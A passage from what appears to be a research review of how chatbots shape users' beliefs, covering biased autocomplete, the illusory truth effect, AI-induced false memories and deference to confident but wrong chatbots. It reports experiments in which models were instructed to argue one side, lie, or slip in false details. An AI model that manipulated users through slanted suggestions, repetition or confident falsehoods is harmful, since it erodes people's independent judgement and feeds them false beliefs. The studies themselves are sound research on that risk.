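A chatbot could do something similar without any trickery. Suppose the shop owner says that the price rise "might have something to do with it", and five messages later the chatbot begins a reply with "Since you've concluded that prices are the main problem". If she doesn't correct it and goes on to explain which customers complained, she is in much the same position as Strandberg's participants. In the Swedish experiments, however, researchers altered written answers that people had just given, and half of the alterations failed. It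 isn't known whether a chatbot's loose paraphrase has the same effect, but this would be easy to test.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Studies of writing tools that suggest how to finish a sentence come closer to testing this process. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with a GPT-3 assistant that the researchers had configured to argue for one side. The assistant changed the opinions in their posts, as rated by 500 independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

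With that design, the writers might have changed their minds just by reading the arguments in the suggestions. Several of the same researchers addressed this in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, *Science Advances*, March 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,582 people in all.

In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing. One group wrote without help. Another saw suggestions from GPT-3.5, which they could accept by pressing the tab key. The suggestions were about 24 words long and always favoured testing. A third group read the assistant's arguments as a fixed list before they started, then wrote alone.

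On a scale from 1 to 5, people who had the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's side than the group without help, or about an eighth of the scale's range. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the fixed list. Williams-Ceci and colleagues conclude that part of the influence comes from people working the assistant's views into their own writing. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, an earlier version of the paper, says only that the added information does not fully explain the effect.

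The caution is justified, because the two groups differed in more than authorship. People who read a list saw each argument once, before they started thinking about their essays, while people who got suggestions saw one argument after another while they were looking for something to say. Timing and repetition could account for some of the difference between the groups.

About 30% of the participants accepted none of the suggestions. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports that the shift occurred even among these people. In the same article, Sterling Williams-Ceci makes a weaker claim, that attitudes shifted "even including" them, which could be true of the average even if these people hardly moved. If they did shift as a group, that would weaken the explanation that people absorb a view by writing it down, though they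 could have borrowed the arguments without accepting the suggested text. They also chose not to accept any suggestions, so they may have differed from the other participants from the start.

The second experiment used GPT-4 and 1,097 people, who had given their opinions weeks earlier. Each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People who wrote with the biased assistant moved from their earlier opinion towards its side, while people who wrote alone did not. This rules out differences between the groups beforehand as the explanation.

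Most people who saw biased suggestions described them as reasonable and balanced, and most denied that the assistant had influenced them. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, called this "the subtlest of manipulations" in the Science News article *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The experiments don't quite establish manipulation, because people are often wrong about what changed their minds, even when it was a good argument. Still, participants could not have guarded against a slant they did not notice.

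In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others about it straight afterwards, but neither approach measurably reduced the shift in attitudes. Williams-Ceci said the team was very surprised, since similar warnings have worked against misinformation. She said a warning might need to appear alongside each suggestion.

The failure of warnings is easier to understand if the suggestions affect which arguments come to the writer's mind. A warning can alert the writer to the slant, but it does not supply the arguments the suggestions leave out. Williams-Ceci mentions biased scanning, in which arguments on one side become easier to recall, as one of three possible mechanisms. The other two are cognitive dissonance, where people adjust their opinion to fit what they have written, and self-perception, where they infer their opinion from it.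 The experiments cannot distinguish among the three. Researchers could look for biased scanning by asking people, after they write the essay, to list every argument they can think of on both sides.

These experiments measured attitudes shortly after the writing task, so they do not show how long the shift lasts or whether months of writing with the same assistant would add to it. The suggestions came a phrase at a time, but they favoured the same side throughout and never became more extreme, so the experiments did not test small steps of the kind used in the study with auditors and jars.

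### Belief after every message

Nearly all studies of persuasion by AI measure people's opinions only once before the conversation and once after it, so they cannot show whether an opinion changed gradually. A person whose rating fell from 80 to 60 may have dropped five points after each of four messages, or twenty after the first and none after that.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked participants to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 after every message. GPT-5 argued for whichever side a participant did not favour, in messages of up to 300 characters, and was allowed to lie. The most detailed results come from 84 people who discussed the statement "Social media are making people stupid" over four exchanges. About two-thirds of them initially rated their agreement at 65 or higher,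 so GPT-5 mostly argued against the statement.

Beliefs changed unevenly. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort the 84 sequences of ratings into two groups. In one group, 44 people barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to GPT-5's side. In the other, 40 people ended about 44 points closer. Their ratings moved a long way early in the conversation, drifted partly back, and then settled. The average across all 84 people was about 23 points, which describes neither group. Someone who saw only the ratings from before and after the conversation could easily conclude that everyone had changed their mind gradually.

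The two groups don't establish that there are two types of person, because an algorithm set to find two clusters will find them. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that the clusters mainly reflect how far people moved overall. People who began with stronger agreement were more likely to be in the group that moved more, perhaps because they had more room to move. The researchers call their findings provisional. The early jump is more informative than the split because it goes against the idea that conversation weakens beliefs at a steady rate.

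Moore and colleagues note that repeated questions can encourage people to keep their responses stable, so asking this often may have affected the answers. Someone who has just typed 70 may hesitate to type 55 a minute later, for the same reason that the auditors may have stuck to their earlier approvals. Such hesitation would make slow drift harder to detect, although it didn't prevent the large early movements.

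GPT-5 was also instructed to argue for its side without hedging, so it stated its full position from the first message, and an early jump is unsurprising. By Sherif and Hovland's account, many people should have rejected a position that far from their own, and perhaps the 44 who barely moved did so. The experiment cannot show what a persuader would achieve by starting with a mild claim and strengthening it step by step. The same method could be used to test this by comparing a persuader that states its full position at once with one that builds up to it.

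Moore and his co-authors also looked at the style of the messages. In a separate group of 32 people, those who received more appeals to the persuader's own credibility moved less, and an analysis of 750 debates from earlier research showed a similar pattern. Factual and emotional appeals made no clear difference in either the group or the debates. But among the 84 people who discussed social media, those who received more emotional messages were more likely to be among the large movers. GPT-5 chose its style during each conversation, so it may have appealed to its own credibility when a person was already resisting.

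The same paper gives a strong reason not to trust results from conversations in which a second LLM plays the person being persuaded, even though long, gradual conversations are expensive to run with people. The researchers had a very simple program repeat one sentence in each turn, "This proposition is true" or "This proposition is false", followed by the proposition. Simulated people running on an ordinary LLM moved about 8 points further on average in response to this program than in response to GPT-5's arguments. In one case, the simulated person's support for government censorship of the internet went from 3% to 92%.

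A simulator that tracked several related beliefs and updated them by fixed rules was less affected by the repeated sentence than the ordinary LLM was, but it was only marginally better at predicting how particular people's beliefs would change. The researchers did not test the repeated sentence on human participants. They assumed that restating a claim does not persuade anyone.

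## Repeated exposure to the same claim

Repeating a simple factual statement makes it seem truer, as Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino showed in 1977. Moore and his co-authors were therefore wrong to assume that restating a claim persuades nobody, though that may be nearly true of opinions people have argued over for years. Hasher's team asked college students to rate the truth of 60 plausible but obscure statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. Examples were "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" (true) and "The capybara is the largest of the marsupials" (false, since it is a rodent). Some statements came back in every session, and the rest were new. With each session the students rated the returning statements as truer, and the false ones gained as much as the true ones, although nobody had offered evidence for either.

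People tend to rate a statement as truer because they have seen it before, which is called the illusory truth effect. It matters for chatbots because a conversation that has settled on one explanation usually returns to it. By the end of her first conversation, the shop owner had read several versions of the claim that her price rise drove customers away.

### Why repetition feels like truth

The usual explanation is fluency, or how easily a person takes something in. A sentence is easier to read the second time. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, people notice this ease more readily than its source, so they treat it as a sign that the sentence is right. Other sources of ease have the same effect. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, cite experiments in which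 people rated unrepeated statements as truer when they were in a clear font or in speech that was easy to understand.

Judging a claim by how easy it is to process is often sensible. People name Paris as the capital of France far more often than any other city, so in ordinary life the familiar answer is usually right. It stops being sensible when a single source repeats a claim for reasons unrelated to whether it is true.

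A newer explanation, the referential theory, is based on how memory links the ideas in a statement. People already associate some ideas, such as "student" and "teacher", but not others, such as "sailor" and "secretary". Each time a statement is repeated, the links between its ideas grow stronger, which makes it seem truer. This theory is compatible with the earlier explanation. It implies that a paraphrase should work as well as an exact repeat, because the meaning is the same.

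### How large the effect is

In 2010, Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies and estimated that repetition raised truth ratings by 0.39 standard deviations in comparisons of the same statements before and after repetition, and by 0.53 in comparisons of repeated statements with new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. Small studies had reported suspiciously large effects, as would happen if researchers left disappointing results unpublished. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, the average repeated statement then gets a higher rating than about 64% of new ones, where 50% would mean no effect.

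The effect is small, but it appears with many kinds of claim. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* lists demonstrations with rumours, opinions, moral judgements, product claims and health information. In the pooled data, news headlines gave a weaker effect (0.17) than trivia, perhaps because people read headlines more warily. Nearly all of this work measures belief through ratings. Udry and Barber (2024), in *The illusory truth effect*, report that repetition also makes people more willing to share a headline, which is a little closer to behaviour but still far from a decision such as cutting the prices in one's shop.

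Lisa Fazio and colleagues reported in 2015 that repetition raised people's truth ratings even for statements that contradicted what they knew, such as the claim that the leopard is the fastest land animal. They suggested that people often judge a statement by how easy it is to process before they search their memory. But a higher rating does not necessarily mean that someone believes the statement. A person may move from "definitely false" to "probably false" and still answer a quiz question correctly.

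An experiment with 1,000 people in Britain shows which statements gain most. Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues (2023), in *Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models*, had participants rate statements for interest, sentiment, importance or truth, and then rate a second batch that included some of the first. They fitted a line relating a statement's average truth rating after earlier exposure, r′, to its average without it, r, on a scale from 1 to 6:

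r′ = r + 0.26 − 0.15 × (r − 3.5)

This line is for statements that people had first rated on something other than truth. A statement in the middle of the scale gained 0.26 points. A doubtful one, rated 2, gained about 0.49, while one that people already found convincing, rated 5, gained almost nothing. Repetition therefore raised belief most for claims that people would otherwise have doubted. This pattern probably doesn't extend to extremely implausible statements, since Ye and colleagues note that repetition has not reliably raised belief in them.

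### The curve flattens

Most experiments repeat a statement no more than three times, but Hassan and Barber used many more repetitions. Participants rated how interesting they found a series of trivia statements, some of which appeared repeatedly. A week later, they rated the truth of these statements and of new ones on a scale from 1 to 6.

| Times seen in the first session | First experiment (51 people) | Second experiment (57 people) |
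|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.76 | 3.64 |
| 1 | 4.27 | 4.26 |
| 3 | 4.51 | – |
| 5 | 4.49 | – |
| 7 | 4.49 | – |
| 9 | 4.69 | 4.78 |
| 18 | – | 4.72 |
| 27 | – | 4.87 |

A single exposure produced about half of the total gain in the second experiment (0.62 of 1.23 points). Eight more exposures added 0.52 points, and the last 18 added only 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

Hassan and Barber describe the curve as logarithmic, meaning roughly that each doubling of the exposures adds the same amount. A logarithmic curve did fit better than a straight line, the only alternative they tested, but the ratings level off even sooner than a logarithmic curve does. If every doubling had added as much as the first exposure did, the average rating would have passed the top of the scale before the 27th exposure. The second time the shop owner reads that customers notice a twelve per cent rise probably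 matters far more than the twentieth.

The researchers used only true statements in these experiments to avoid leaving anyone with false beliefs, so repetition made people more accurate. A chatbot that kept repeating correct advice would have the same effect.

The effect also lasts for at least a month. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr (2021) tested 567 people immediately, a day, a week and a month after they first read a set of statements. The effect shrank over time but appeared at all four points. A journal had reviewed their plan before they collected the data, which makes selective reporting unlikely.

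### Judging a claim when it first appears

Repeating a claim increases belief in it much less when people judged whether it was true on first encountering it. In the data that Ye and colleagues pooled, the effect of repetition was 0.47 standard deviations when participants had simply read or heard the statements, and 0.42 when they had done an unrelated task with them. When they had judged whether each statement was true, the effect was 0.10, with an interval that includes zero. Griffin and colleagues found the same within one experiment, where people who had first rated a statement's truth did not rate it any higher the second time.

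This protection seems to come from critical evaluation, because judging a claim brings relevant knowledge to mind before the claim has become familiar. Alternatively, people may remember their first rating and repeat it. Griffin and colleagues' data also fit this explanation, since first and second ratings of interest, sentiment and importance agreed too. The protection may not last, as Ye and colleagues cite experiments in which it had disappeared after about two days. That would explain why Hasher and her colleagues found the effect even though their students judged truth in every session, because the students had two weeks to forget their earlier answers.

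General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference in the pooled data. But when researchers indicated that a particular statement was false, for instance by correcting it afterwards or attributing it to an unreliable source, people later rated it as less true than a new statement. Simple labels such as "disputed" had no clear effect, but only five results tested them, and the findings on other kinds of cue also rest on small numbers. A cue about the source may help only if people still remember it when they judge the claim.

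The shop owner would therefore gain little from a notice under the chat window saying that AI can make mistakes. It should help more if she asked herself, the first time the chatbot blamed her prices, whether her takings fell in March, because by the sixth time the claim would already feel familiar.

### When repetition backfires

Advertisers have long known that people tire of a repeated message, which they call wear-out. In 1979, John Cacioppo and Richard Petty played students a recorded argument about a university policy one, three or five times. Agreement rose at first and then fell. The thoughts the students listed showed that this was because counterarguing, which means producing objections to a message while receiving it, declined and then returned. Cacioppo and Petty concluded that a few repetitions give people time to take in the arguments, but after that they become bored and irritated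 and start looking for faults.

Hassan and Barber saw no such fall, even after 27 exposures. One difference is that they used trivia, such as statements about giraffes, which isn't meant to persuade anyone. In an experiment by Thomas Koch and Thomas Zerback, which Hassan and Barber describe, people read a newspaper interview with the founder of a microcredit scheme. The claim that microcredit had reduced poverty appeared in it one, three, five or seven times. Repetition made the claim more believable, but it also made readers suspect an attempt to persuade them, trust the speaker less and resist the message.

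The effect of repetition therefore depends largely on whether people notice that someone is trying to persuade them. This is hard to miss in an advertisement. Hassan and Barber cite a meta-analysis in which people's attitudes to an advertised product improved over about ten exposures and then got worse.

### What changes when a chatbot does the repeating

Suppose the shop owner asks on Monday whether a loyalty card would help, and the chatbot replies that it might win back customers who left over price. On Thursday she asks for a window poster, and it suggests "Prices you'll remember". The following week she asks what to tell her bank, and it drafts a paragraph about recovering from the March price increase. She has now met the claim that prices were to blame three times, in different forms and in response to her own requests. She would probably say that the chatbot had told her this once.

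Repetition still seems to work when a claim is reworded, and the new wording should not weaken the effect. In the pooled data, the effect was 0.63 standard deviations for reworded statements and 0.36 for exact repeats. Only 16 of the 366 results involved rewording, and the difference was not statistically reliable, so the data do not establish that rewording works better than exact repetition.

Gaps between conversations may also make repetition more effective. Hassan and Barber expect repetitions to have more effect when they are spread out, and report preliminary results from their laboratory that support this. It is a guess, though a reasonable one given the microcredit experiment, that people resist less when the repetition comes inside an answer they requested.

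Repetition could also help narrow the options the owner considers, even if she never forgets an explanation. According to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, the effect appears reliably only when people judge familiar and unfamiliar statements side by side, so that some feel easier to process than others. A person choosing among explanations is in that position. If she has read about prices in a dozen replies and about the car park in none, the price explanation has an advantage that doesn't come from evidence. Nobody has yet compared a chatbot that states a claim once with one that works it into its answers over several weeks.

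### False memories

Two experiments come fairly close, but they measured memory rather than belief in a general claim. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that misleading questions or other people's accounts can alter what a witness remembers. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues call this the misinformation effect in *The history of an idea*. It does not require repetition. The shop owner would show it if she told a friend that customers had complained about her prices in March, when only the chatbot had mentioned such complaints.

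*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2025) compared a chatbot with a written text. Each of 180 people read an article about Thai elections, drug development or shoplifting in Britain. Two groups then read an AI summary of the article, and two others discussed it with GPT-4o. In each pair, the AI gave one group accurate information and mixed false details into what it gave the other. A fifth group neither read a summary nor used the chatbot. Everyone then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had been in the article. Five of the questions were about the false details.

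People who had talked to the misleading chatbot reported the most false memories. They also remembered fewer of the true points and were less confident in their memories. According to the abstract, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, reports that this increase was too small to distinguish from chance. With only 36 people in each group, the study could have missed a moderate effect of the summary.

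The experiment shows that a misleading conversation did more damage than a misleading text, but not that repetition was the reason. A chatbot may state a false detail, return to it when the user asks about it and mention it again in closing, whereas a summary usually states it once. But a conversation also takes more time and makes people put things in their own words. Counting how often each false detail came up in the transcripts would be a first step in testing whether repetition mattered, although people who asked more about a detail may already have been more interested in it.

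In an earlier experiment, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, showed 200 people a video of a crime and then asked most of them misleading questions about it through a survey form, a scripted chatbot or an LLM chatbot. People questioned by the LLM chatbot formed about three times as many false memories as the control group, and significantly more than those who took the survey.

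Chan and colleagues write that the LLM misled 36.4% of users and the survey 21.6%, but these percentages seem to be shares of the possible false memories, not of people. People who took the survey had an average of 1.08 false memories out of a possible five, which is 21.6%. The share of people with at least one false memory could be quite different. The chatbot with a fixed script produced no more false memories than the survey, so a chat window alone was not enough to increase them. The LLM could respond to what a witness had just said, and may have confirmed mistakes as it did so.

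### Weeks of use

The longer studies test repeated use of an AI system, which is different from repeated exposure to the same claim. Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot published the best-known one in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. Participants judged whether groups of faces were more sad or more happy on average, and they called slightly too many groups sad, about 53%. The researchers trained a simple image-recognition network on these answers, and it exaggerated the bias, classifying 65% of the groups as sad. New participants then made the same judgements and saw the network's answer each time. Their share of "sad" answers rose from about 50% to 56%.

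This is a feedback loop in which a machine picks up a small human bias and passes it back amplified. Every trial showed new faces, so no claim was repeated, but the AI's answers consistently leaned in one direction, as the biased writing assistants' suggestions did. The task was perceptual, and the network was not an LLM. The result makes it plausible that people absorb an AI adviser's tendencies through practice, but it does not show that they come to believe its claims.

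*Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) recorded LLM conversations over a longer period. In spring 2025, 770 Italian adults each had four conversations, a week apart, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-chat V3 or Mistral Large. Each person kept the same model and topic throughout. The topics were climate change, anxiety about mathematics and health misinformation. The models were instructed to point out fallacies in the person's opening argument, and the website encouraged people to argue back.

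After each conversation, participants rated from 1 to 100 how convinced they still were of their initial arguments and how much the conversation had changed their opinion. These ratings are limited evidence of persuasion. Participants gave no comparable rating before the first conversation, and every group used a chatbot, so a fall in conviction over the four weeks could have many causes. People are also poor judges of what has influenced them, as most users of the biased writing assistants were. Only 29% of the 2,644 people who registered ended up in the final data, and they were presumably more patient than the rest.

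Talk2AI studied repeated use. The models replied to whatever people wrote, and no one controlled which claims came up again from week to week. But the researchers have published all 3,080 conversations, so someone could count how often a model returned to the same point and check whether people who saw it more often ended up less attached to their own arguments. This would show only a correlation, because a model may well repeat itself most to people who resist.

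### Simulated participants

Studies that last for weeks lose many participants, so simulating participants with LLMs is appealing. Griffin and colleagues seemed to show that this could work. In addition to their 1,000 human participants, they simulated 1,000 with text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3. Repetition raised truth ratings by 0.54 points in the simulated group and 0.26 points in the human group. It didn't change either group's ratings of interest, sentiment or importance.

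Other models did not show the same resemblance. In *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?*, Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) had four LLMs act as social media users. Each model scrolled through five short feeds that all included the same post, then rated that post and three new ones from 1 to 7. The table shows the average rating of repeated posts minus that of new ones.

| Model | Truth | Importance | Interest | Sentiment |
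|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4b-it | +0.98 | +0.61 | +0.08 | +0.70 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1.01 | +1.18 | +0.53 | +0.38 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.11 | −0.32 |
| GPT-5-nano | −0.04 | 0.00 | −0.26 | −0.08 |

Repetition appears highly persuasive when Qwen is used to simulate people, but appears to have no effect when GPT-5-nano is used. These are small models, and larger ones might behave differently. Bouleimen and colleagues recommend Gemma as the closest to human behaviour because its truth ratings rose more than its other ratings did. But repetition also made Gemma rate posts as more important and more cheerful, which did not happen with the people in Griffin and colleagues' experiment.

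## Authority, confidence and the decision not to check

The shop owner could check the price explanation in ten minutes by looking up her weekly takings. Whether she does depends partly on how much she trusts the adviser who gave it. An authority cue is a sign of expertise, status or confidence that encourages people to accept a claim without checking it. A doctor's white coat is one example, and a chatbot's confident prose can be another.

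### Experts and orders

In 2004, Chanthika Pornpitakpan reviewed five decades of research on source credibility, which researchers usually treat as a combination of expertise and trustworthiness. Credible sources were generally more persuasive than less credible ones, but the advantage tended to shrink when people learned who the source was only after the message. A less credible source could be more persuasive with people who already agreed, perhaps because they didn't trust the source to make the case well and so thought of extra arguments themselves. If so, credibility works partly by reducing how much people think, whether or not they already agree.

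In 2009, Jan Engelmann and colleagues scanned people's brains while they chose between a certain payment and a lottery, sometimes with a financial expert's recommendation on the screen. The advice shifted their choices toward what the expert recommended. Activity in several brain regions rose and fell with the value of the options when people chose without advice, but the researchers found no reliable link when advice was shown. They concluded that people had left the expert to work out what the options were worth. However, the experiment was small, and failing to detect a link is weak evidence that people weren't weighing the options themselves.

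Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, with their gradually rising shocks, also depended on authority. An experimenter ordered participants to shock another person. They did not know that the shocks were fake and the other person was acting. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 participants continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Many protested as they continued, so their obedience did not mean they thought it was right. When two experimenters gave contradictory orders, nobody reached the maximum.

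The shop owner can close the chatbot window whenever she likes, so the research on expert advice is a better guide to her situation than Milgram's.

### A chatbot that is secretly wrong

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave people seven puzzles that each had a tempting wrong answer. In the classic puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

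In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult GPT-4o whenever they wished. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. The third experiment added a reward of 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, as well as feedback after every puzzle on whether people had got it right. The table shows the share of puzzles people solved.

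| Experiment | Without the chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third, no reward or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third, reward and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when its answers were correct and lowered it by 14 when they were wrong (15 in the paper's abstract). People were also more confident in their answers with the chatbot (77.0% on average) than without it (65.3%), although about half of its answers were wrong. Their confidence did not fall reliably as they received more wrong answers.

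The second experiment gave some people only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, this limit reduced accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Among people who consulted the chatbot at least twice, those under time pressure solved 71.3% of the puzzles when the chatbot was right, but only 12.1% when it was wrong. Time pressure did not make people noticeably more likely to open the chat, or to follow a wrong answer once they had. They followed 72.3% of wrong answers under time pressure and 74.6% without it.

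Rewards and feedback had a clearer effect. With them, people who had opened the chat rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 20.0% otherwise. Shaw and Nave take this as evidence that people can be brought back to checking. But in the table, people seem to have become better at the puzzles generally, with no sign that wrong advice lowered their scores by less. Access to a chatbot that gave wrong answers lowered scores by about 19 points with rewards and feedback, and by about 12 points without. The difference between these losses may be chance, because the scores for working without the chatbot come from one puzzle per person.

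### What the 80% figure means

The most quoted result from these experiments is that people accepted the chatbot's wrong answers 80% of the time. That figure (79.8%) is from the first experiment and covers only the puzzles on which people opened the chat and got a wrong answer. They opened it on 52.8% of the puzzles for which it would have been wrong, so they followed bad advice on about 42% of those puzzles (0.798 × 0.528).

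Even this overstates how often the chatbot caused wrong answers, because its wrong answer was the one that intuition suggests anyway, and more than half of the answers from people working alone were wrong. If the chatbot had no effect when people left it closed, the whole 14.3-point loss in accuracy came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which they opened it, so accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). That assumption is plausible, because people in the later experiments who opened the chatbot no more than once did about as well as people without it.

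Of every 100 people who opened the chat and got a wrong answer, about 80 repeated it, and about 27 would otherwise have solved the puzzle. Most of the others would probably have made the same mistake alone. By the same reasoning, a right answer helped about 46 of every 100 people who opened the chat and got one.

Shaw and Nave call adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny "cognitive surrender". They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which someone delegates part of a task but stays in charge, as with a calculator. They counted following a wrong answer as surrender, and rejecting it and solving the puzzle as offloading. Their experiments had 1,372 participants in total, including a small extra online sample. When people consulted the chatbot and its answer was wrong, they surrendered in 73.2% of cases, offloaded in 19.7%, and rejected its answer but gave another wrong one in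 7.1%.

This classification uses people's answers to infer how they thought. But people would give the same answer whether they worked through the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing, copied the answer without reading the explanation, or had already thought of 10 cents and opened the chat to confirm it. The accuracy figures show that people often failed to catch errors, but they don't show how many people tried to catch them.

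### When deferring is sensible

Shaw and Nave say that surrender is "not inherently irrational", because deferring to a statistically better system can be the best policy. Their data support this, even though the chatbot in the first experiment was right only about half the time. People with access to it solved 51.3% of the puzzles on average, compared with 45.8% for people working alone.

If p is the share of answers that the chatbot gets right, and people use it as they did in that experiment, the average change in their accuracy in percentage points is

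25.2p − 14.3(1 − p)

This is positive when p is above about 36%. With a chatbot that was right 90% of the time, people would solve about 67% of the puzzles, so someone who only wanted more right answers should use it.

Independent judgement includes the ability to reject bad advice. In the first experiment, people who opened the chat followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, so they had only a slight ability to tell the two apart. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, and people who scored higher on a short reasoning test were less likely to. Having a chatbot also raised confidence by 11.7 points, about twice as much as it raised average accuracy.

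The shop owner also has less reason to defer to the chatbot than someone solving puzzles does, because she has no record of how often it is right about why small shops lose business.

### Giving up "I don't know"

People can usually decline to answer a question. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether they still use this option when an AI can supply an answer. In five experiments, 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, got almost all of the questions wrong.

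People declined between 17% and 44% of the time without AI, depending on the experiment, but only between 1% and 8% of the time when AI was available. The result was much the same whether the advice appeared automatically or people had to ask for it.

In the second study, people with AI answered about 10% of the questions correctly, compared with 28% for people without it, but their average confidence was 75.9 out of 100, compared with 29.6. Some participants earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The money did not reliably change how often they declined. When the researchers repeated the experiment with a reminder of the stakes before every question, the rate of declining rose from 2% to 8% among people with AI, still far below the 41% among people with the same stakes but no AI. The money did make people ask for advice less often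 and answer more accurately.

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that AI may change the threshold at which people think they know enough to answer. A simpler explanation also fits their figures: the threshold may have stayed the same while the AI's advice raised people's confidence above it. When gains and losses are equal, answering is worthwhile only if a person is more than 50% sure. People with AI who were playing for money reported an average confidence of 73.5, so by their own estimate they were right to answer. The two explanations call for different remedies, because urging people to be more cautious would address the threshold but wouldn't correct their mistaken confidence.

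The researchers argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the results, because the advice was wrong. But participants didn't know that, and they may have had good reason to expect an AI to know about films. When the researchers tried the questions on newer models, including GPT-5.5, the models often answered correctly, except on the hardest one. The experiments show that people can accept a fluent answer that deserves no weight instead of saying "I don't know", but not that it was unreasonable for them to give the answer some weight.

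### Learning that an adviser is unreliable

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that whether people stop trusting an assistant that keeps making mistakes depends on whether anyone tells them about the mistakes. Participants answered 30 questions on physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant and could change their answers. In the first three experiments, the assistant was GPT-4.5, which the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer and allowed to lie.

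The assistant argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations with some people, and for the wrong answer in all four with others. In the fifth conversation, it always disagreed with the participant. The table shows how often people then switched to its answer. In the first two experiments, the last question was one they had been unsure about. In the third, it was the question they had been most confidently right about, so the assistant argued for a wrong answer. Some people in that experiment got only a one-line hint naming an answer, with no conversation.

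| Last question | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Unsure, told the right answers | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure, not told | 90% | 89% |
| Confident, told the right answers | 67% | 21% |
| Confident, not told | 38% | 48% |
| Confident, hint only, told | 25% | 6% |
| Confident, hint only, not told | 19% | 16% |

When people learned the right answer after each conversation, they relied much less on the assistant that had been wrong. Without this feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The instructions had told everyone that the assistant might sometimes be wrong and that they should think critically.

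In the first experiment, the researchers estimated that about 40% of unsure people would have switched by chance, given how little confidence they had in their first answers. More than that switched even when the assistant had four known errors.

Trust also seems to start high. Jones and colleagues had expected the helpful assistant to earn people's trust over the conversations, but most of the change they found was a loss of trust after errors people knew about. In the second experiment, people who got no feedback followed the unhelpful assistant as readily as the helpful one in the final conversation, even though they said afterwards that it had been wrong more often.

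People rarely get such prompt, clear feedback outside the laboratory. If the shop owner cuts her prices, she may not find out for months whether that worked. If the car park reopens in the meantime, her sales may recover and make the chatbot look right.

Prior knowledge can partly replace feedback. The researchers pooled the conversations in which the assistant's past record could not explain the result. In these, people who had been 50% confident were about as easy to persuade of a wrong answer as a right one. Among people who had been 90% confident, the assistant had an advantage of about 17 percentage points when it argued for the right answer. People who had been confident and right were the hardest to persuade.

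The fourth experiment compared GPT-5 with human advisers who had the same instructions to persuade. People agreed with GPT-5 in 83% of all conversations and with the human advisers in 65%. In the last conversation, GPT-5 persuaded people 55% of the time if it had been right in half of the first four conversations, and 90% of the time if it had been right in all four. For human advisers, the earlier record made no reliable difference (45% and 51%). One possible reason is that people expect software to be consistent, so they give its record more weight. Another is that the human advisers often explained even right answers badly, so people may not have given them credit for being right.

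### Confident wording and detail

Confidence can itself be a cue of authority. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 Americans rated factual claims and opinions from 0 to 100, read a single AI response to each, and rated them again. Each response was hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain, or emphatic ("undoubtedly"). It contained either one fact and one citation or several of each, with statistics.

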